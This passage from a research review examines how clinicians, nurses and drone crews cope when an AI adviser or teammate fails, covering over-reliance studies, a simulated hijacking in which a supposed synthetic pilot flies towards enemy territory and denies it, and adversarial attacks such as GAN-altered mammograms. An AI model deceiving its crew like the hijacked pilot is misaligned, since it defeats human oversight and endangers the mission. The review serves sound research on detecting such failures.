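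The evidence that the benefit was missing is stronger than the evidence of harm. Individual scores in the last block varied widely, and the 12.5-point gap is only about 1.75 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap is also based on ten recordings and 24 people in each group.

### Why the participants doubted themselves

After the experiment, six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed. In the forcing group, however, participants became less confident in their first answers, although those answers were as accurate as before. Their confidence was measurably lower by the third block, and their trust in the AI only by the fourth.

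One reason may be that physicians cannot tell from a disagreement who is wrong. When a physician and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. A physician who is right 78.5% of the time, and who believes the AI is right 96% of the time, should conclude that the AI is right in about 87% of their disagreements, so it is reasonable for the physician to doubt their own judgment early on.

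The number of disagreements between the physician and the AI should eventually show that the AI has become unreliable. The last column of the table assumes a physician who is 78.5% accurate without the AI and whose errors are independent of the AI's.

| Block | AI accuracy | False alarms | Missed abnormal sounds | Expected disagreements in ten recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 | 2.7 |
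| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 | 7.9 |

A physician who believed the advertised accuracy of 96% would expect to disagree with the AI about 2.4 times in ten, which is close to the rate in the first block. The last block probably had more than three times as many disagreements. But a physician would see the same pattern if the recordings were getting harder or the physician was getting tired, and participants received no feedback on which answers were right. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led participants to question their own judgement instead of the AI.

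The evidence that confidence fell *faster* than trust is also weak. On five-point scales, confidence after seeing the advice fell from 3.39 to 3.04 over the experiment, and trust fell by almost the same amount, from 3.40 to 3.03. Participants rated their confidence for every recording but their trust only twice per block, and trust ratings varied much more between people. A fall of the same size would therefore take longer to become statistically detectable in trust.

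Two features of the design complicate the result. The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue or practice could have contributed to the decline, although the steady unaided accuracy suggests that neither had a large effect. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken, so they cannot tell how much of that block's result came from the mismatch and how much from the wrong advice. The forcing group gave its first answers to the same mismatched material and stayed about as accurate as before, so the mismatch probably did not make the sounds much harder to judge, but it may have made people more willing to accept a second opinion.

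The malfunction was also extreme. Anyone who noticed that an AI was wrong every time on a yes-or-no question could reverse its answers and always be right. Real faults are likely to be subtler or intermittent, which would make them harder to notice but less damaging per case.

### What changes when people learn the outcome

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which participants answered a question, heard a language model's argument and could then change their answer. When participants learned the right answers, they adjusted their reliance to the model's quality, but only partly. A consistently unhelpful model still persuaded people 61% of the time when they had been unsure of their first answer. This rate fell to 21%, which was not significantly above chance, only when people were very confident and had feedback that the model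 was unhelpful.

In final trials without feedback, the models changed people's beliefs 89% of the time when initial confidence was low and 44% of the time when it was high. Confidence in one's own answer thus seems to protect against bad advice. If so, the heart-sound participants' loss of confidence left them less protected just as the AI was getting worse.

Abrupt failures are easier to notice than gradual ones, but recovery can still be slow. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), participants chose moves with the help of an AI whose quality dropped after 20 trials. The share of final choices that were advantageous fell from 70% in the ten trials before the drop to 21% in the five trials after it, then rose to 33% in the next five. Participants' initial answers, given without the AI, showed no comparable change, so the decline came from the advice. Of the 48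 participants whose earlier scores were high enough to analyse individually, only four (8.3%) got back to at least 90% of their own earlier level. Some of the others might have done so if they had been given more than ten trials to recover.

People may still follow advice that they have begun to distrust. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot experiment in which participants, mostly nurses, trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones on average but accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgment. Profession and task could each explain the difference, since the dermatologists were classifying images in their own specialty and the nurses were judging short written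 cases.

### Nurses and a misleading prediction

A machine can work well on most patients and badly on a few, so it can become unreliable for the person using it without deteriorating over time. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, tested this kind of failure with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, and published the study in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases, some without AI help and others with the AI's estimate of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both.

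Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10, and did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account, reports that participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

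The percentages appear to be relative to how well participants separated emergencies from non-emergencies without AI. They do not count correct answers, so a loss can exceed 100%. For example, a nurse working alone might give emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of three points. A 60% gain would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% loss would close it, so the ratings would no longer distinguish the two kinds of patient. At a loss of 120%, the nurse would be slightly more worried about the non-emergency patients than about the emergencies.

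The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses without AI found easy, so the two should have been able to cover for each other. But participants consistently misjudged these easy cases when they came with a misleading prediction. The researchers' later analyses indicated that participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong. The researchers think the prediction changed how people assessed the patient in the first place, and reject the idea that participants had stopped trying or had consciously left the decision to the AI.

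Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, and annotations alone had an effect similar to that of predictions but weaker. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) adds that performance collapsed even when the highlighted data did not support the wrong prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo thinks "swept everything else away". If that is right, part of the harm came from how the screen looked rather than from the advice itself, and a less prominent display might have done less harm.

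These figures come from the cases where the AI was most right and most wrong, so they do not show the effect of a typical error. Nearly all the participants were students, and ten cases gave them little chance to learn what the algorithm was bad at. The study's size is a strength, however. The same laboratory usually works with 20 to 30 participants, which is too few to compare several kinds of display across good, mediocre and bad predictions with much precision.

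### Faces and mammograms

The AI in the nurses' experiment made a graded prediction about a patient's future. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler task, in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The advice came from FaceNet, a face-recognition model that was right on about 93% of the pairs, so the wrong advice came from real model errors.

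In the first of three experiments, 94 participants recruited through universities judged 192 pairs of faces. They did 19.3% better when the AI's prediction was accurate than when it was inaccurate, and when it was inaccurate they did worse than their unaided baseline. In the third experiment, with 75 participants recruited online, performance was 29.2% lower on inaccurate predictions. Half of its trials also showed a similarity percentage for the two faces. The percentage made participants more certain of their answers and improved their accuracy by 1.13% overall, but it did not help them when the AI was wrong.

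The first experiment is also relevant to the heart-sound participants, who had been told that their algorithm was 96% accurate. Kokje and colleagues used the same algorithm in three blocks, but told people it was 95% accurate in one, 70% accurate in another, and gave no figure in the third. The stated accuracy made no significant difference to how often people accepted wrong predictions, which gives little support to the idea that people defer because of a high advertised accuracy. But only 14 of the 192 pairs had wrong predictions, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and participants tended to accept wrong predictions more often when the stated accuracy was high.

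Comparing people's performance with right and wrong advice can exaggerate the harm the wrong advice does. The pairs FaceNet got wrong may be hard, in which case people would have made more mistakes on them anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* addressed this by running the AI in every consultation but showing its suggestions in only some of them. When physicians could see a wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations, or 57%. When the wrong suggestion was hidden, they made the same mistake in 19 of 47, or 40%. On these figures, most of the apparent over-reliance would have occurred without any advice. The remaining difference of about 16 points was not statistically significant, so it is unclear how much harm showing the suggestions did.

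The same caution applies to the best-known figures on automation bias in radiology. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image is for cancer. The radiologists believed that an AI was advising them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

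| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly reduced the radiologists' errors when the advice was wrong, though by less than half. The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so the experienced radiologists' advantage appeared mainly when they had to disagree with the system. The comparison is between correct and incorrect suggestions, not between aided and unaided reading, so it does not show how many mistakes the advice caused. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, also points out that the system was simulated. The results describe how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI when the experimenters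 set the advice's error rate at 30%.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then the same 60 with a commercial AI six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI had got wrong. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The difficulty of the cases can't explain the drop, because the same people read the same images both times.

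The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious, the readers correctly cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, in which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone but only two did so with the AI. The AI had marked three areas with suspicion scores of 35% or less, and these low scores may have reassured the readers.

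Another possible explanation is that readers had become more reluctant to recall women for further tests by the second reading, which was always the one with AI. They would then have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy cases whatever the AI displayed. To rule this out, half the readers would have had to use the AI first. The eye-tracking data are consistent with some loss of scrutiny, but the change was small. On the missed cancers, the readers' rate of fixations (pauses of the gaze) fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second.

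AI can also improve mammogram reading by changing where people look. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This is efficient if the AI has marked the right area, but if it has marked nothing, a reader who searches the same way may not look at a cancer long enough to recognise it. Lowering the AI's threshold for marking areas would make it miss fewer cancers, but would also slow readers down. In the study by Taib and colleagues, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases without any marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

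### Average gains and severe losses

These experiments seem to conflict with a larger body of evidence that AI helps people. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies. Among those that compared clinicians working alone with clinicians using AI, 76 of 87 reported positive outcomes (elsewhere the review gives the total as 86). Strong, Rogers and colleagues caution against reading such counts as an estimate of how well the teams work. They classed results as positive by each study's own measure, which ranged from accuracy to time saved and user acceptance. Most studies measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

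The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), roughly enough to lift an average performer above three quarters of those without AI. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

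The same researchers have since built *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself, using AI agents to search for studies, select them and extract the data. Its October 2026 release, which covers 420 papers on generative AI, found almost the same pattern, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better member. The gain is based on 1,955 results, but the shortfall is based on only 171 because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Removing outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains over people alone, so the average gain may be somewhat inflated.

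Advice can improve accuracy on average and still cause severe losses on individual cases, as the team-accuracy formula shows. Compared with working alone, a person gains r(1 − h) when the machine is right and loses r·h when it is wrong. For someone who is right 80% of the time, the loss on a wrong case is four times the gain on a right one, even if they follow bad advice no more often than good advice.

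The table shows the effect over 100 cases for a person who is 80% accurate unaided and follows the machine 60% of the time.

| Machine's accuracy | Correct answers gained where it is right | Correct answers lost where it is wrong | Net change from 80 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 11.4 | 2.4 | +9 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 0 |
| 70% | 8.4 | 14.4 | −6 |

In the first row, a researcher who reported only the average would find a useful gain, from 80% to 89%, but would miss that the person's accuracy fell from 80% to 32% on the five cases where the machine was wrong. Several of the mammography and nursing experiments deliberately selected such cases, so they measured this second effect. The two results are consistent, but using either to predict how a team will do in practice requires knowing how often the machine is wrong.

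That frequency changes when a machine degrades. The two meta-analyses averaged over whatever mixture of right and wrong advice each experiment supplied, and did not test whether results differed between the two. Few of the original studies would have allowed such a test. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, another scoping review, found only 13 studies that analysed correct and incorrect advice separately. Those studies often found that incorrect advice lowered diagnostic performance, though experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow it.

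The 2024 meta-analysis found that when people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people classified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In a similar task with fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI was again 73% accurate, and the combination reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore the machine. The meta-analysis result is harder to reconcile with the heart-sound experiment, where participants were better than the AI from the second block onwards, yet its advice made them worse.

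The results may differ because the heart-sound AI's weakness was new. People can learn where a consistently mediocre adviser tends to fail, but these participants had just seen a good one and had ten recordings in which to notice each change. The 2024 finding may also be less general than it looked. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams outperformed people alone by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger member, but not when the people were.

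Learning also depends on finding out who was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the research had overlooked design features that help people learn, such as telling participants the outcomes of their decisions. When participants were told the outcomes, human–AI combinations tended to do better relative to the stronger of the human or the AI alone, but this result is tentative because the studies also differed in other ways. The published averages may therefore underestimate what people could achieve with an adviser whose weaknesses stay the same and whose mistakes are soon revealed. When a model used to screen for heart murmurs breaks, its weaknesses change and the clinician does not soon learn of its mistakes.

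## Experiments with crews whose machine pilot fails or is hijacked

The physicians and nurses in the advice experiments could have judged every case without the AI, but members of a crew can't ignore a teammate that goes wrong, because each controls something the others need. Nancy Cooke and colleagues at Arizona State University study such crews in a simulator modelled on the ground control station of the Predator, a US Air Force drone. A navigator, a pilot and a photographer operate one aircraft together and try to photograph as many ground targets as they can in 40 minutes. In the experiments described here, they communicated only by text message.

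The navigator knows where the aircraft should go next, how fast and how high it may fly there, and how close to the target it must get. The pilot controls the aircraft but doesn't have this information. The photographer knows what altitude and speed the camera needs. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) sets out the order in which the crew has to share this information. First the navigator gives the pilot information about the target, then the pilot and the photographer negotiate an altitude and speed, and finally the photographer tells the other two whether the photo is good. One silent member can stall the other two even when they are doing their own jobs well. The pilot doesn't know where to fly if the navigator says nothing, or whether to stay or move on if the photographer sends no feedback.

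In these experiments, nobody can do the job alone, which makes mutual failure likely but hard to measure. The definition compares a team with its sound member working alone. Without that baseline, the experiments can only compare one kind of crew with another.

### Crews whose synthetic pilot works normally

In the first experiment, 20 crews of three volunteers each flew five missions. The researchers told the navigator and photographer in half the crews that their pilot was a computer, although every pilot was another volunteer. Average mission scores were almost identical, at 256 points for crews who believed they had a computer pilot and 259 for the rest. But *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019), which summarises all three experiments, reports that the crews with the supposed computer pilot planned less and were less efficient at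 each target. Simply believing that a teammate is a machine seems to change how people coordinate with it.

In the second experiment, ten of the 30 crews had real software as their pilot. It consisted largely of about 2,500 if-then rules and a store of facts, so it was not a learned component in the sense used here. Ten other crews had a volunteer as pilot, and ten had an experienced experimenter who followed a script for asking teammates for information at the right time.

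Crews with the software pilot matched the volunteer crews' overall performance but processed targets less efficiently, and their efficiency fell over the missions. This appears to be the study the National Academies committee described, in which people gradually adopted the agent's habit of waiting to be asked. Crews with the experimenter as pilot did best on both measures, which suggests that a pilot who coordinates well can also improve the rest of the crew.

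### Three ways to fail

The third experiment introduced faults. An experimenter in another room played the pilot, using a restricted vocabulary like the software's. The navigator and photographer believed the pilot was a synthetic agent. Each crew flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart. Every mission after the first included one display failure, which the researchers call an automation failure, and one pilot failure, which they call an autonomy failure. The hijacking happened once, near the end of the tenth mission.

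| Fault | What happened | What the crew had to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display failure | The pilot's or photographer's screen lost readings such as altitude and speed | Get the readings from a teammate who could still see them | 65% |
| Pilot failure | The pilot kept asking a question that a teammate had answered, left before the photo was taken, or set the altitude for the wrong target | Notice the mistake, then resend the information or send the pilot back | 64% |
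| Hijacking | The pilot flew towards enemy territory and denied it | Notice the route and report it to "intelligence", another experimenter | 41% |

The success rates come from McNeese, Demir and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*. They report 22 crews, while the 2019 summary reports 20. The counts may differ because McNeese and colleagues left out two crews when sorting them by performance.

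Nine of the 22 crews (41%) stopped the hijacking. If each crew had had a 65% chance of stopping it, nine or fewer would succeed only about 2% of the time. The gap is therefore probably not just luck, although it may have causes other than the hijacking itself.

One likely reason for the gap is that the hijacking was harder to detect than a failed display. When a display fails, the person using it immediately sees that something is missing, and a teammate still has the correct reading. In the hijacking, the pilot's messages gave no sign of trouble, so someone had to compare them with the aircraft's actual course and trust the course over the messages. A clinician who hears a murmur while the screen shows "normal" faces much the same problem.

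The rates for display and pilot failures were nearly equal, but crews recovered from them differently. In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues used the timing of messages to estimate how long crews took to work out a new way of coordinating and put it into practice. By this measure, crews were more resilient to display failures. Demir and colleagues suggest that pilot failures were less explicit and took longer to identify, and that people may have trusted the pilot too much and themselves too little.

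Excessive trust does not explain the crews' results in the later missions well. Cooke (2019), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, reports that crews got better at overcoming display failures as the missions went on, but worse at overcoming pilot failures. Over the same period, McNeese and colleagues found that average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale. If too much trust had been the main problem, crews should have become better at overcoming pilot failures as their trust fell.

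*Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* (Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, 2021) used the same simulator, again with a person playing the AI. Under degraded conditions, people volunteered more information to each other but less to the supposed AI, possibly because they had lost trust in it. A pilot that has misunderstood its instructions needs people to repeat them, so a crew that tells a faulty pilot less could prolong the fault. This would be a mutual failure, with the fault and the crew's withdrawal reinforcing each other, though none of these experiments tested the whole loop.

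A simpler possible explanation for the decline is the order of the faults. The most severe pilot failure, in which the pilot acted on the wrong target's settings, occurred in missions 4, 8 and 10, so two of its three occurrences were in the last three missions. The fall in trust is also hard to interpret because the experiment had no crews whose pilot worked normally throughout.

### Measuring how predictable a crew is

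The researchers wanted to know whether crews that varied their communication recovered better. They measured predictability with a recurrence plot, a grid that compares every minute of a mission with every other minute. For each minute, they recorded which members had sent a message. They marked a point on the grid wherever two minutes had the same pattern, with the same people writing and the same people silent. When several consecutive minutes repeat an earlier sequence, their points form a diagonal line. Determinism is the share of points that lie on such lines:

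determinism = points on diagonal lines / all marked points.

Suppose that over six minutes the messages come from the navigator, pilot, photographer, navigator, pilot and photographer, one per minute. Minutes 4, 5 and 6 repeat minutes 1, 2 and 3, so the three matches form one line and determinism is 100%. If the last three messages come in reverse order, each person still sends two messages and there are still three matching pairs of minutes, but no sequence repeats, so determinism is 0%.

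In the second experiment, crews with the software pilot were the most predictable on average, and crews with a volunteer pilot were the least. Crews with the experimenter as pilot fell in between and performed best. Determinism, the measure of predictability, was 52% for one example crew with the software pilot, 34% for one with a volunteer and 47% for one with the experimenter. The researchers concluded that crews need enough routine to work quickly and enough flexibility to adapt when something unexpected happens. But the measure ignores the content of messages and counts shared silence as a repeated pattern, so some of the software crew's apparent rigidity came from minutes when nobody wrote anything.

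The 2019 summary compares two crews in the final mission of the third experiment. Determinism was 48% in the crew that did well and 54% in the crew that did badly. The paper calls the better crew "more rigid", although its lower determinism means it was less predictable. A six-point difference between two crews is weak evidence either way.

The two crews' behavior is more informative. In the better crew, all three members wrote more during every fault, and the crew overcame every fault, including the hijacking. The other crew communicated more during the display failure and solved it. But its navigator took no part in handling the pilot failure, and its photographer either did not notice the hijacking or did not see what the others needed. *The Complex Dynamics of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2018) also compared one strong and one weak crew and found more flexible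 communication in the strong one. The researchers chose these crews for their results, so the comparisons can suggest what helps but cannot show how often it does.

Cooke reports an analysis suggesting that the kind of flexibility that helps a crew depends on the fault. Crews that overcame pilot failures tended to quickly reach their largest change in how they handled the controls and the aircraft, while those that overcame display failures tended to take longer to reach their largest change in communication. A pilot flying at the wrong altitude needs prompt correction, but replacing the information from a lost display may take a longer exchange of messages.

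Crews that send more new kinds of messages do not always perform better. Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, counted messages outside the normal routine whose content, sender or recipient was new for that crew. High-performing crews averaged 46 per mission and middle-performing crews 22, but low-performing crews averaged 36, which was not significantly different from the high-performing crews' average. Some crews may have been trying new approaches that worked, and others may just have been confused.

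### Telling and asking during a failure

Harrison, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Strategies in Human-Autonomy Teams During Technological Failures*, looked more closely at what the 22 crews wrote. They distinguished "pushing" (offering information or suggestions unprompted) from "pulling" (asking for information), and compared how many messages of each kind high-, medium- and low-performing crews sent per minute. The table shows the high- and low-performing groups.

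| Situation | Pushing, high performers | Pushing, low performers | Pulling, high performers | Pulling, low performers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 1.18 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Display failure | 1.59 | 1.42 | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| Pilot failure | 2.04 | 1.50 | 1.63 | 1.39 |

All groups communicated more during failures. The best crews sent still more of both kinds of message when the fault was in the machine pilot rather than in a display. The weakest crews responded to both faults at about the same rate. The groups did not differ in total message count, so the difference was in what crews wrote and when.

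The best crews asked more questions during pilot failures, although Harrison and colleagues had expected good crews to ask fewer under pressure, because offering information before anyone asks saves time. Asking may help a crew find out what a confused teammate has misunderstood. But in one of the failures, the pilot asked the same question repeatedly. The researchers counted the pilot's messages too, so the fault produced some of the extra questions.

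These results show how successful crews communicated, but they do not establish that communication predicts recovery. Harrison and colleagues used the same performance groups as McNeese and colleagues, who formed them partly by how many failures each crew overcame. A crew that solved a problem quickly could have a higher message rate because it spent fewer minutes on it. A stronger test would measure communication in the early missions and use it to predict recovery in the later ones. Training some crews to coordinate differently would test the cause directly, as Johnson, Demir and colleagues did with 30 teams in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (2021). Harrison and colleagues did not analyse the hijacking, so even a strong result for the other two faults might not apply to a pilot that gives false information.

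### Was the hijacking really harder?

The hijacking came in the tenth and busiest mission, which had 20 targets, or one every two minutes, compared with about one every three and a half minutes in earlier missions. It was also the last mission of a session that took about seven hours with breaks, and each crew had already dealt with a display failure and a pilot failure earlier in the session. A tired, overloaded crew might also have missed an ordinary pilot failure at that point.

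The fairest comparison would therefore be with pilot failures in the same mission, but the published rates are averages over nine missions. Crews had become worse at handling pilot failures by mission 10. If, for example, only half of them overcame the pilot failure in that mission, that would be 11 crews, compared with the nine that stopped the hijacking. Demir and colleagues left the hijacking out of their analysis because it occurred only once. Having some crews face the hijacking in a quiet early mission would have separated its effect from that of workload.

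During training, the experimenters had pointed out the dangerous location to the navigators and told them to raise the alarm if the aircraft headed there. This should have made the hijacking easier to catch, but 13 of the 22 crews failed to stop it. A real attacker would probably not choose a destination that the crew had been warned about. The experiment gives good reason to think that crews can miss a hijacked teammate, but it does not show how much harder a hijacking is to handle than an ordinary fault.

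Noticing a cyberattack may be a crew's main difficulty. In *An Investigation into the Information Requirements for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Crew*, Liggett, Venero and Thomas (2017) put five two-person drone crews through simulated cyberattacks. They found that alerting the crews improved performance at both levels of attack, though the size of the benefit is uncertain with so few crews.

Having a person play the pilot let the researchers give every crew the same faults at planned times. The crews thought the pilot was a machine, so their reactions were real. But the researchers devised the faults, and someone who understood the task performed them. A learned pilot might fail in stranger ways, or behave inconsistently enough for the crew to notice. The experimenter also simulated the hijacking by following instructions, so the experiments don't measure how easily an attacker could take over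 a real system. Studies of attacks on learned models address that question.

Newer work has only partly filled this gap. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) had crews of three steer a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. Twelve crews with a supposed AI pilot did worse than ten all-human crews, especially on harder courses. Humans working with the supposed AI also talked less and made more control movements. However, an expert played the AI, and it had no planned faults. The all-human crews took part in one phase and the others in the next, so differences between the phases could have contributed to these results.

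Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024), in *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews*, paired a human operator with an automated pilot on a simulated surveillance mission. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) used learned agents built on the language model GPT-4 and found that they coped with disruption less well than people did. But it tested people and agents in separate groups and left mixed teams to later research.

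## Experiments with deliberate attacks on the AI teammate

Small changes to an image of a turtle can make a classifier label it a rifle, though a person still sees a turtle. In an IEEE Spectrum article on military AI, the philosopher David Danks argued that because such attacks rarely affect people, they need not be destabilising as long as a person works with the machine, recognises the attack and guides the machine back to sensible behaviour.

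This argument for human immunity assumes that people see the input the attacker altered, notice that the machine's answer is wrong, and keep to their own judgement when the machine disagrees. All three assumptions seem safe in the turtle example, because anyone can recognise a turtle and nobody would defer to a machine that called it a rifle. Each is less safe when a clinician is straining to hear a faint murmur.

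In an early experiment, reported in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 people recruited online looked at handwritten digits, some of which the researchers had altered to fool a neural network. People could still read the great majority of the altered digits. But they didn't see a machine's answer, so we can't tell from this experiment what they would have done if a machine they trusted had misread a blurry 3 as an 8.

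Fan and colleagues, whose simulation showed how lost trust can limit an attack, describe attacks that fool the model as "only halfway successful", because a person may still reject the output. They warn that an analysis that ignores this will overstate the damage. Only experiments with people can measure how much protection the person adds.

### When both members see the altered input

Danks admitted that the first premise often fails in intelligence work. Sensors and surveillance systems produce more data than people can look at, so AI selects what they see. Some sensors may send only what they flag as unusual and discard the original image. Even when the evidence is available, people may not have time to look at it. In these cases, they have nothing to compare the AI's output with.

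An attacker can also change the evidence that both the human and the AI use. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested this with mammograms in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They trained a model to detect breast cancer, then altered the mammograms with a generative adversarial network, a type of AI that produces realistic images. The network removed cancerous tissue from images of women with cancer and inserted it into images of women without cancer.

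The diagnostic model had classified 363 of the original test images correctly, but it misdiagnosed the altered versions of 251 of them (69.1%). Removing a cancer was more effective than adding one. The model missed 42 of the 44 cancers that were removed (95.5%) and reported cancer in 209 of the 319 healthy images to which one was added (65.5%).

Five breast-imaging specialists then looked at a mixture of real and altered images and marked each as real, not real or unsure. They did this once before and once after a training session in which they compared 100 real images with their altered versions.

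| Reader (years of experience) | Altered images spotted, before and after training | Real images recognised, before and after | All images judged correctly, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% | 61%, 58% |
| 2 (13) | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% | 58%, 57% |
| 3 (12) | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% | 67%, 75% |
| 4 (7) | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% | 82%, 82% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% | 53%, 46% |

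Before training, readers in the study spotted between 29% and 71% of altered images. This range, the study's headline figure, makes some readers look better than they were, because a reader who calls many images fake will catch more fakes. Reader 5 caught 44% of the altered images but also failed to recognise 39% of the real ones, so this reader's overall accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Taking longer did not help much. Reader 5 spent 136 minutes on the 436 images in the first reading, while Reader 4, the most accurate, spent 51.

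The readers' average accuracy over all images was 64% both before and after the training, although Zhou and colleagues thought it showed promise, especially for experienced readers. Reader 3 clearly improved. Reader 2 caught more fakes after training but recognised fewer real images, which suggests that this reader had become more suspicious without becoming more skilled.

Unlike the perturbations in the human-immunity argument, the changes to these images alter what a person sees. If someone has removed a cancer from a mammogram, "no cancer" is a reasonable reading of the altered image, though it is wrong about the patient. A radiologist could make the same mistake without being influenced by the model. This would be a common-cause failure, like the one caused by the worn-out stethoscope microphone.

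The readers did not diagnose the images or see the model's answers, so the experiment did not measure how well a team would perform under attack. They also knew they were judging whether images were real, which radiologists do not normally have to do. But radiologists at work have patients' notes and earlier scans, which might reveal that a tumour has vanished.

Zhou and colleagues expect experts to catch the subtler kind of attack, in which added noise changes the model's answer but not the visible anatomy, because the answer won't match the image. This repeats the human-immunity argument, and the evidence on ordinary machine errors counts against it. In the British mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, which used unaltered images, readers caught far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they could see its output than when they could not. A false "normal" caused by an attack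 would look the same on the screen as one caused by an ordinary mistake, so there is little reason to expect readers to catch it more often.

### Perturbations that also affect people

Small perturbations designed to fool neural networks may also affect people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports experiments in which people saw an image briefly and chose between possible labels. The perturbations made them more likely to choose the wrong label, even when the right one was available.

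Any added noise could make an image harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers also showed images with the same perturbation flipped vertically. Flipping keeps the perturbation's overall strength and texture, but it no longer lines up with the picture beneath. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of the attack from the effect of added noise. The researchers concluded that the particular direction of the perturbation mattered to human vision, and that people and networks share some weaknesses.

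According to a later paper, *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), the perturbations lowered people's accuracy by about 10% when they saw the images for 60 to 70 milliseconds. The 2018 researchers suggested that such a short glimpse leaves the brain little time to check its first impression against what it knows. If so, the result has little bearing on mammogram readers, who look at each case for much longer. It may matter more for drivers or drone operators who get only a glance.

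Time pressure could also weaken the other premises. Fan and colleagues cite research in which people with tight deadlines tended to follow the AI, while those with more time could check its suggestions. A hurried person might therefore be slightly easier to fool and less likely to check, though these experiments did not test the two effects together.

### When people notice and lose trust

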